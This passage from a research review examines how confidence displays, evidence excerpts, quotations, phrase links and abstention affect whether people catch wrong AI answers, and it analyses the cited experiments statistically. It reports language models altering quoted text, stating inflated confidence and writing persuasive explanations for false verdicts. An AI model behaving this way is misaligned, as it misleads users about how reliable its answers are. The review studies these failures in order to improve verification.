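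### Explanations for and against a claim

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had already found a similar pattern with an older model. They asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to each judge 20 claims, half of them false. The claims were hard to judge because they came from a game in which players write statements meant to fool others. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third saw an explanation GPT-3.5 wrote from those passages, a fourth saw two explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against, and a fifth saw both the passages and the single explanation.

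People judged claims correctly 59% of the time with no help, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. Checking a claim took 2.5 minutes with passages and one minute with explanations. The averages don't show how people did on the roughly 22% of claims where the model's own verdict was wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
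| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the model was wrong, people who saw its explanation did worse than people with no help. If we count agreement with the model's verdict as acceptance, d′ is about 0.9 for passages and 0.7 for explanations, and c is 0.35 for passages and 0.76 for explanations. The comparison is loose because people with passages never saw the verdict and could agree with it only by reaching the same one themselves. But the pattern resembles the later result, and Kim and colleagues also found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

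Participants who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, the model labelled as false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would remove one of the few signs of error in an explanation.

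Showing explanations for and against a claim reduced overreliance, but people then had to decide which to believe, and GPT-3.5 could argue well for either side. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers, the supporting explanation said he ranked third and the opposing one said fifth. Some participants believed the supporting one. In about 40% of cases, people chose the side that seemed more convincing, which is a poor test of truth when the same model wrote both. Sometimes the model failed to argue its assigned side and both explanations reached the same conclusion, which was a better clue.

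The value of showing both sides therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. If a model were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did here, then compared with a single explanation, explanations for and against would prevent about 10 wrong acceptances per 1,000 claims. They would also cause 133 more mistakes on claims the model had judged correctly. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong verdict were at least about 13 times as harmful as doubting a right one. Plain passages did about as well as the two explanations in both columns of the table.

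Adding an explanation to the passages didn't help either. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages, but when the model was wrong they judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who saw the passages alone. With only 16 people in each group, this drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the passages cancelled the effect of a wrong explanation.

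People can also trust a bad explanation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's step-by-step reasoning. It reports that trust in the model was higher where people agreed more with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82), and that people detected fewer of the errors where trust was higher (a correlation of −0.45).

### Evidence panels

Some products put the evidence in a panel that readers can open without leaving the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested such a panel with 208 people. Participants saw an AI's verdict on a claim, a certainty percentage and two boxes that opened to show documents. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. The researchers removed the names of the sources so that participants would have to judge the text.

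Participants most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they had an explanation. Those with an explanation used the documents less, but turned to them when the explanation seemed incomplete or flawed. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. The readers who most need a document panel may therefore use it least, although the experiment doesn't show whether trust caused the choice.

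In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true. People often read the documents and ignored the AI. They had enough time and two short documents, so they had little need for its verdict. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), 560 participants rated the accuracy of true and false answers from a language model, which comes closer to measuring how many errors people catch than asking what they found useful. Search results displayed beside the answers lowered the ratings of false answers but not of true ones, as a display that reveals errors should. The results of *Trust Me on This* (2026) were less encouraging. Supporting passages raised trust more than other kinds of explanation on factual and technical questions,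 but people largely ignored them on subjective questions, and their trust did not always match the quality of the answer.

### Quotations

A quotation is the shortest form of evidence. A language model generates quotations word by word, like any other text, so it may change the source's wording, though readers reasonably assume that the words are the source's own. *EVis+* (2026) describes a research tool for exploring geoscience data and reports an audit of all 1,338 passages that the tool had quoted from scientific papers.

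| Match with the papers | Share of quotations |
|---|---|
| Exact | 24.1% |
| At least 90% similar | 41.9% |
| 60% to 90% similar | 26.8% |
| No adequate match | About 7% |

Of the quotations with a match, 95.4% named the right paper. Many of the altered quotations may have kept their meaning, but a similarity score can't guarantee that, since removing "not" from a long sentence leaves it more than 90% similar to the original.

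This fault is easy to prevent. Software can search the source for the quoted words and drop any quotation it doesn't find, or the model can give only the location of a sentence and let the software copy it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of quotations in clinical answers, also requires that every claim have a quotation and that the quotation be enough to establish the whole claim. Software can't check that last requirement just by comparing text, because deciding whether a quotation is sufficient takes judgment.

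Answers that stay close to their sources are generally easier to check. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), people evaluated seven systems, ranging from search engines, which show the sources' own words, to models that write freely. Freer text was more concise and better matched the reading level users asked for, but it took more work to verify.

### Links from each phrase to its source

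Another approach keeps the model's wording and links each phrase to the matching words in the source. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested this with summaries of medical records, shown side by side with the records themselves. Pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching part of the record. A phrase that GPT-4 had invented either had no link or led to related text that might contradict it. In one example, a summary mentioned tests to monitor blood pressure, while the linked text described the condition as stable and told the patient to continue the current treatment.

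Twenty people answered questions about the records, some with the links and some without. Where the summary contained a real GPT-4 error, they answered correctly 70% of the time with links and 12.5% without, and took 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. Few displays have produced an effect this large. But each question pointed readers to the part of the summary that was wrong, which wouldn't happen if they were just reading the summary, and a typical record was only about 300 words long. The links didn't make people more confident in their answers.

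Two later experiments with students reached opposite results on wrong answers. *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that links phrases in an AI's answer to highlighted text, images or map locations on the web page. Each of the 92 students used it for half of their tasks. In *HoT* (2025), the model repeats the question and highlights the important facts both there and in its reasoning. 63 students checked answers to maths and reading problems, either with or without the highlights. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the published averages.

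| | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PageGuide*, no highlights | 60% | 71% | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| *PageGuide*, highlights | 70% | 86% | 1.60 | 0.28 |
| *HoT*, no highlights | 72% | 79% | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| *HoT*, highlights | 55% | 84% | 1.14 | 0.45 |

The first kind of highlight helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while the second mostly reassured them. One likely reason is that the browser extension took people to a web page that existed independently of the model, and saved them from searching through a long timetable or a crowded map. The other highlights connected two pieces of the model's own text, and the question was usually short enough to read anyway. If a model copies the numbers in a maths problem correctly but adds them up wrongly, these highlights mark only the correctly copied numbers.

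The positive result has weaknesses. Each figure for wrong answers is based on only about 184 judgments, so the ten-point gain is about two standard errors. Some tasks involved several web pages, and people without the extension complained that they could not see the relevant information at all. On single-page tasks, which are closest to checking an ordinary answer, overall accuracy rose from 53% to 62%. Nguyen and colleagues also report that highlights cut the average time from 73 seconds to 67, but their averages without highlights are 77 and 80 seconds for the two kinds of task, which can't average to 73.

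*HoT* suggests that its highlights would still improve people's accuracy in practice, because models are right more often than they are wrong. Its figures support this when a model is right more than about 75% of the time. Even then, people would accept more of the model's errors while their overall accuracy rose, as with the invented display A. The students were also faster with the highlights, averaging 47 seconds instead of 62, so a company that measured only speed and overall accuracy would probably adopt them.

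### What an excerpt leaves out

Passages, quotations and phrase links show the reader only part of a document, and the missing part may reveal the error. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. The model's verdicts were right 80.4% of the time for those claims and 67.6% of the time for the rest. People shown the passages also did worse when evidence was missing. One participant had to judge the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The passages mentioned a few tours, but the participant found nothing about eleven and judged the claim true.

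Readers may not realise that the evidence they are shown is incomplete. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people rated excerpts that software had selected to support a model's answers. One excerpt, from a police report, named the reporting officer as an involved officer but left it unclear whether he had used force. One participant found evidence more trustworthy when it contained the same keywords as the question and answer. Matching words show that an excerpt is on the right subject, but a wrong answer and the passage that refutes it often share nearly all their words.

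The way software finds an excerpt can make this worse. Irons and colleagues' search formula selected paragraphs that resembled the answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. This did little harm when the software searched only one accurate article, because the paragraphs closest to a wrong answer would often contradict it. On the open web, a search for text resembling a wrong answer is likely to find pages with the same mistake. Searching with the question alone, or looking for passages that contradict the answer, would reduce this risk.

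Phrase links can also be wrong. When clinicians checked 159 links in the medical summaries, they found 129 fully correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect, mostly because the summary itself was wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a bad link could make a false phrase look sourced, and *LAQuer* (2025), which lets readers select part of an answer and look up its source, gives a similar warning. Checking by hand is slow. The clinicians needed 10 to 25 minutes for each summary of about 150 words.

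A safer design would show the highlighted sentence within its paragraph, keep any table headings and dates that apply to it, and let the reader scroll through the rest of the document. Readers could then check a single fact quickly and still read on when an answer draws on several parts of the text. Irons and colleagues gave each person only one form of evidence, so their experiment can't show whether people with both would read past the highlighted sentence.

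## Showing confidence in words, numbers and highlighting

Readers can take in a confidence display faster than they can read evidence, even evidence placed beside the answer. The display may be a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", a percentage below the answer or a colour behind doubtful words. If the GPT-3.5 tool had shown the 4Runner's cargo figure in red, people might have asked a second question. But readers can't examine a colour the way they can examine a quoted passage. Its usefulness depends on the confidence estimate it represents and on how readers interpret that estimate.

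### Where a confidence value comes from

Developers have three main ways to get a confidence value, which Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compare. The cheapest uses the probabilities that the model calculates anyway as it generates each word. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues on medical questions, the software turned them into an uncertainty for each word:

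uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's pieces)

Suppose the model generates a drug's name in three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The average of their natural logarithms is −0.30, which converts back to a probability of 0.74, so the word's uncertainty is 26%.

Word probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, which is only partly related to truth. The word "large" may get a low probability because "big" would have fit equally well, and a popular misconception may get a high one because the training text repeats it. Many companies also don't give outside developers access to these probabilities.

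The second method is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation, but the model generates the number the same way as the rest of its text, so it may depend on how the developer words the request. It may also depend on whose answer the model is rating. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own than to answers presented as a user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were attributed to the user and as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model.

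The third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the replies agree. If seven out of ten replies date an event to 1848, two to 1849 and one to 1850, the agreement is 70%. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the replies by meaning and calculates how spread out they are:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. In this example, H is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and 2.30 if they gave ten different dates. Measuring agreement is a good way to detect guesses, because a model that is guessing tends to give a different answer each time. It misses errors that the model makes consistently, and ten replies take about ten times as much computation as one.

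None of these methods tests whether a source is right. A grounded model may generate the same advice on eating rocks ten times out of ten because its context contains the same satirical page each time.

### Calibration and separation

A confidence value is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that turn out right. Of all the answers with a confidence of 80%, for instance, 80% should be right. To check this, a tester collects answers whose correctness is known and sorts them into bins by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

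ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Calibration alone doesn't help a reader find the errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system has an ECE of zero if it gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, although right and wrong answers then get the same score. Researchers therefore also measure separation, usually with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

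Take three invented systems that give the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right.

| | Confidence shown | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| System B | 96% on 75 answers (72 right), 32% on 25 answers (8 right) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| System C | 99% on the same 75 answers, 90% on the same 25 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.17 |

Systems A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B separates right answers from wrong ones. System C badly overstates its confidence in the 25 doubtful answers. A product that put a warning on every answer with confidence below 95% would still flag the same 25 answers with C as with B, and catch 17 of the 20 errors. The Brier score, which combines calibration and separation, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A and C have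 about the same Brier score, even though A doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

If a product prints the confidence percentage, calibration and separation both matter. If it only uses the percentage to decide where to put a warning, separation matters much more, because the developer can adjust the threshold. Some methods of correcting confidence scores improve the expected calibration error (ECE) by making all the scores nearly equal, so *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does not mark the best ECE in some of its tables.

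### How well current models do

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books and facts that the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing score. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was among Google's newer models.

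On tasks closer to office work, overconfidence is common. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, with each model answering every question three times. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Its answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time when it had only the relevant documents.

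The published figures also allow a test of separation. Suppose a product placed a warning on every answer with a stated confidence below 90%.

| Model and documents | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, relevant documents only | 8 of 13 | 18 of 110 |
| Fable 5, irrelevant documents added | 14 of 23 | 23 of 95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 0 of 21 | 0 of 102 |
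| GPT-5.6 Sol, irrelevant documents added | 4 of 26 | 1 of 97 |

The warning would catch about 60% of Fable 5's errors but hardly any of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A different threshold might work better for GPT-5.6 Sol, but nearly all its scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for one. These counts are small and come from repeated questions, and the automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong. With irrelevant documents added, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a confidence of 80% or more, but that share fell to about 50% when Sánchez provisionally corrected the grading.

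A model's stated confidence can be far less accurate on problems at the edge of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its average stated probability was 61.7%, and it settled 10.3%. Few users ask about open conjectures, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model whose confidence is accurate on easy questions will be as accurate on hard ones.

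In practice, a model can also be reasonably well calibrated but poor at separating right from wrong answers. In one test in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of only 0.075 but an AUROC of 0.67. In another, its ECE was 0.025 and its AUROC 0.85, so results on one set of questions are a poor guide to results on another. In that second test, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than agreement between ten replies did for three of the four models, and it required far less computation.

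Models may also hedge in their own words. Tao and colleagues trained a small model on human ratings to convert phrases such as "probably" into numbers, then applied it to answers to SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. GPT-5's default wording had an AUROC of 0.50, which means its hedges didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Telling it to hedge when unsure raised this only to 0.53, while asking for a number gave 0.72. The order was reversed for Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.82 when told to hedge and 0.49 when asked for a number. These are 2025 models, but the reversal suggests that developers have to test each way of expressing confidence with each model.

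### Hedging phrases

Some of the researchers who ran the experiment with the fictional AI Theta had already tested hedges. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group had no AI, and the others saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. In one of these groups, half the replies included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half included an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". Everyone could also use any other resources.

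People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly than people who saw no hedges. A follow-up analysis traced the gain in correct answers to reduced overreliance, although people still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. Earlier marketing research by Oba and Berger had found that hedges were more persuasive in the first person ("I feel like") than in an impersonal form ("It feels like"), so the researchers had a reason to expect a difference. But a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in the other is weak evidence that the two wordings differ.

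The researchers hedged replies at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. Hedging may have helped by prompting people to look the answer up. It may also have helped because people were too ready to accept answers in a test where half were wrong, so anything that made them more doubtful would raise their score.

An invented example shows how much this second explanation could matter. Suppose readers accept 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are wrong, readers judge 60% of them correctly. If hedges made readers more doubtful but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, their accuracy could rise to 65%. With a product that is wrong 5% of the time, the same change would cut their accuracy from 87% to 65%, because they would reject so many right answers. Random hedging is therefore useful in experiments but would work poorly in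 a real product, which would need to hedge mainly where the model is likely to be wrong. GPT-5's default wording did not do that.

### Coloured highlighting

The researchers who ran the car experiment later tested highlighting in a second experiment with 120 people. On the task with the misleading reply, 26% of people shown no highlighting chose the right car. Two versions of confidence highlighting raised this to 58% and 53%. If the three groups were about the same size, chance is unlikely to explain either gain.

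Few displays have had such a large effect on decisions, but the conditions were favourable. The low-confidence colour marked the error, so the experiment tested how people respond to a correctly placed warning but not how often a product would place one correctly. Even with the right words marked, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

Other studies of highlighting have had mixed results. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that Do and colleagues (2025) found that highlighting a reply by how factual each part was made it easier to check and increased trust. The extra trust helps only if it goes mainly to correct answers. Bo and colleagues found that highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers, and Li and Aral's orange highlighting lowered trust. These last two results are consistent with highlighting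 mainly making readers more doubtful.

Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish their tasks faster. Knowing which code they are likely to edit is more useful to programmers than knowing which code was hard for the model to predict.

### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing uncertainty against a control with no uncertainty display, in groups of 48 people. One group saw red highlighting on individual words, darker where uncertainty was higher. Another saw a diagram of the model's reasoning with a score for each step. A third saw a bar below the answer, labelled with an overall uncertainty percentage. Every group saw the same answer text. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

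| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.2% | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Word highlighting | 88.1% | 58.3% | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Score for each step | 81.6% | 50.6% | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| One overall score | 76.8% | 56.3% | 0.57 | 0.45 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. People judged 65.7% of answers correctly without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. Word highlighting barely changed how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, but it made them more likely to accept both, as the invented display A did. Perhaps when people saw only a few red words in a paragraph, they assumed the rest had passed a check.

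The low d′ for the overall score suggests that this display made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the gap of about 0.4 is only two standard errors, even if every judgment is treated as independent. The researchers' test found no significant difference between the displays in how much acceptance depended on correctness. The article's text gives slightly different acceptance rates, adjusted by a statistical model. These give a d′ of 0.90 without a display, 1.02 with word highlighting and 0.60 with the overall score. The safest reading is that the score didn't help and may have done harm.

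This result is surprising because the overall scores were fairly informative. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the four correct answers had 52%, 21% and 7%. Someone who rejected every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have caught three of the four errors, or 75%. Participants who saw the score caught 44% of the errors.

Participants may not have known how to use the uncertainty score. Asked whether the drug dupilumab received US approval for asthma before chronic rhinosinusitis, the model answered no, with an uncertainty of 87%. Taken literally, "no" had a 13% chance of being right, so the better answer to this yes-or-no question was yes. Yet above the bar were two confidently worded paragraphs supporting "no", including reasons why regulators might have dealt with the sinus condition first. Readers had to choose between the text and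 a number that contradicted it. One participant wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". Another used the score as a prompt to investigate and had to "really dig" when it was around 50%.

People shown a diagram with a score for each reasoning step opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display. They seem to have studied the diagram instead of the sources, although the same model produced both the scores and the answer.

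### The meaning of "85%"

Warren and colleagues found further evidence that readers interpret confidence figures in different ways. They interviewed eight people who used AI chatbots and showed them displays such as "85%" below a reply about a medicine. Some took the figure as the probability that the reply was right. Others took it as the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

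These readings lead to different behaviour. Suppose a reply with 20 statements is marked 85%. A reader who takes this as a probability thinks the whole reply is probably right, while one who takes it as the share of statements that are true expects three false ones and may look for them. A reader who thinks 17 statements came from the source may trust those 17 even if the source is poor, and one who thinks the system has checked every statement has no reason to check any. A label could prevent some of this confusion by saying what the number means, for example "About 85 in 100 answers with this score turn out to be right". The company would have to test that claim on the kinds of questions its users ask.

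The same researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot reply about snake plant care, an acceleration calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw no confidence display or only source icons. The rest saw high or low confidence shown as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed. The researchers varied the confidence level independently of whether the reply was right or wrong.

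On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of replies at 3.77 when the replies showed high confidence and 3.62 when they showed low confidence. They also rated correct replies at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The displayed confidence, which was unrelated to whether a reply was correct, therefore changed ratings about as much as correctness did. The researchers detected no difference in the effect of displayed confidence between correct and wrong replies. One of the wrong replies recommended starting the blood-pressure drug at five times the correct dose.

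Both differences are small. Because people rated a screenshot instead of acting on an answer, the experiment can't show how many would have taken the wrong dose, but it does show that readers don't automatically discount a misplaced sign of confidence. Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, though, people initially trusted replies with percentages less than replies labeled "high confidence" or "low confidence".

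The researchers then told participants whether the reply was right. Trust in wrong replies fell by 1.4 points on average. Trust also fell more overall among people who had seen high confidence. One interviewee said that a confident wrong answer would make them "very mad" and that they would probably stop using AI. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid overstating confidence, at least where users eventually find out the truth, though for most questions they never do.

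### How much a display can help

A confidence display can improve discrimination directly only as far as its values separate right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory gives an estimate of the limit. Under the theory's usual assumptions, an AUROC converts to a d′ for the display:

d′ of the display = √2 × z(AUROC)

If the reader's own doubts are independent of the display's errors, the best possible combination of the two is:

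combined d′ = √(d′ of the reader² + d′ of the display²)

The table applies this to a reader who cannot judge the answer and to one with a d′ of 0.99, like the people in the medical experiment who had no display.

| AUROC of the display | d′ of the display | Best d′ for a reader who can't judge | Best d′ for a reader at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.17 |
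| 0.85 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.77 |

The values 0.67 and 0.85 come from Claude Sonnet 4.6's two tests. With the weaker value, a reader who already has some ability to judge would gain little even from using the display perfectly. Readers with no view of their own, such as the people choosing cars, would gain more. Real gains will usually be smaller than those in the table, because a popular misconception can mislead both the model and the reader.

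This explains much of the difference between the experiments. In the second car experiment, the warning colour marked the error. The signs of confidence in the large experiment on ratings and the random hedges both had an AUROC of about 0.5, so neither could help people spot the wrong answers. In a related experiment cited by Kim and colleagues, Radensky and colleagues varied the accuracy of a music recommender's expressed confidence. Accurate confidence raised trust the most and did not encourage overreliance.

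The medical experiment is the exception, because its overall scores separated the answers well but people made poor use of them. A display needs a good signal to point readers to errors, but readers also have to understand it and believe it over the fluent text beside it.

### How often a warning is right

Many products would show a warning only on doubtful answers instead of a score on every answer. If 5% of answers are wrong, 1,000 answers include 50 wrong ones and 950 right ones. A detector that flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would put warnings on 35 wrong answers and 95 right ones. Only about 27% of those 130 warnings would be correct, even though the detector is fairly good.

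The result depends heavily on how common errors are.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Correct warnings per 1,000 answers | False alarms per 1,000 answers | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 50 | 88% |
| 20% | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% |

In an experiment where half of the answers are wrong, a warning would nearly always be correct. In an everyday product, the same warning would usually be a false alarm, and it would become less reliable as the model improved unless the detector improved too. The figures for Fable 5 are similar to the invented ones. When it was given only the relevant documents, 11% of its answers were wrong, and a warning on answers below 90% confidence would have been correct in 8 of 26 cases (31%).

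False alarms often cause the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described in industry and transport, and chatbot users could start ignoring warnings for the same reason. They get less feedback than pilots, which could slow their loss of trust in warnings but could also stop them from learning that warnings are worth heeding. None of the confidence-display experiments described here followed people long enough to find out.

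A warning that is correct 27% of the time can still be useful to someone who acts on it. If each check takes two minutes, checking all 130 flagged answers takes 260 minutes and finds 35 errors, or about seven minutes per error. Checking all 1,000 answers would take 40 minutes per error. Warnings are most useful for choosing what to check, because a user who rejected every flagged answer without checking it would lose 95 right answers to avoid 35 wrong ones.

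Readers may also treat the absence of a warning as reassurance. Suppose that without warnings, people accept half of the 50 wrong answers, or 25. With warnings, they accept 80% of the 15 wrong answers that aren't flagged, which is 12. If they accept only 20% of the 35 flagged errors, the total falls to 19. But if they learn from false alarms to ignore warnings and accept half of the flagged errors, the total is about 30, which is worse than the 25 they would accept without warnings.

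Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested *U-Lens*, a display that ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer, marks the exact words in question, explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used scores from the same statistical model. Each of the 18 participants used both displays to review an answer, with a limit of five checks per answer.

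U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check. They spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on sound statements, compared with 1.75 with the sentence labels, and finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Its effect on their verdicts is less clear. They judged 72.5% of the checked statements correctly, compared with 62.5% with the labels, but that difference could be chance. The study had no group without a display, and the researchers avoided answers that were almost free of errors, so false alarms would be more common in everyday use. The averages for checks also don't fit a sample of 18 (0.13 would be two checks of sound statements among 16 people), so some data may be missing.

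Part of the benefit seems to have come from the explanations. One participant asked about the simpler labels, "what exactly are you questioning?" When a sentence with several names and dates is only marked red, readers have to work out which one is in doubt. With a warning that the location may be wrong, they know what to look up and can quickly dismiss a false alarm.

U-Lens also made some participants less attentive to unmarked text. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". A product could mention that unmarked text may also contain errors, but a general notice is easy to ignore. It could also lower the threshold for marking text, which would leave fewer errors unmarked but cause more false alarms, or it could hide doubtful claims altogether.

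## Declining to answer

An answer system can also abstain, which means declining to answer all or part of a question when the answer is doubtful. If the withheld answer is wrong, readers don't have to spot the error. But abstention also removes some right answers, because no system can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong. If the GPT-3.5 tool had replied that it couldn't confirm the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats folded, the people choosing cars would not have seen a false figure, but they would have had to look further for the correct one.

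### Reasons for not answering

A reply without an answer can have several causes, and readers should draw a different conclusion from each.

| Cause | What the reader can conclude | A sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | The answer may be easy to find elsewhere | Search for it |
| The search found nothing relevant | The documents lack the answer, or the query missed it | Try other words or other documents |
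| The question has a false premise | The thing in question probably doesn't exist | Correct the question |
| The question has several meanings | Each meaning may have its own answer | Choose a meaning |
| The company's policy forbids an answer | Nothing about whether the model knows | Ask a professional |

Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller and gets only an apology can't tell whether the system found no dose or the company doesn't let it discuss doses. They might wrongly conclude that no limit exists. Questions can be unanswerable in more ways than the table shows. AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, covers six kinds, according to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026).

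Some abstentions are hard to recognise. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. In one set of conditions, 12.7% of replies declined in the first sentence, and another 7.7% also gave no answer but did not make that clear at the start. In three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were of this second kind. A reader who skims such a reply may mistake it for an answer because it discusses the right subject.

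A model can also decline and guess in the same reply. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models after strengthening an internal signal that makes them abstain. Four mostly declined outright. The fifth, Qwen 3.5, declined outright in 28% of replies and abstained but still attempted an answer in another 60%.

Product designers can use a fixed label above the text to show why the system declined to answer, rather than relying on the model's wording. The software can detect whether a search returned no documents or a policy filter blocked the reply.

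### When an answer is worth giving

Whether a system should answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm an error does. Score a right answer as 1 and an abstention as 0, and let a wrong answer cost t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the answer has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above 0 when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The system should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. This penalty plays the same role as k in the comparison of displays, where accepting a wrong answer was k times as bad as losing a right one.

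A hypothetical system with perfectly calibrated confidence answers 100 questions. Its confidence is 96% for 50 of the answers, 80% for 20, 60% for another 20 and 20% for the last 10.

| Threshold | Answers given | Errors shown | Right answers withheld | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 22 | 0 | 56 | −120 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 14 | 2 | 62 | −50 |
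| 0.9 | 50 | 2 | 30 | 46 | 30 |

Each threshold gives the best score under its corresponding penalty. Raising the threshold prevents more errors but loses more right answers for each error prevented. The lower threshold removes eight errors and two right answers, while raising it to 0.9 removes another 12 errors and 28 right answers.

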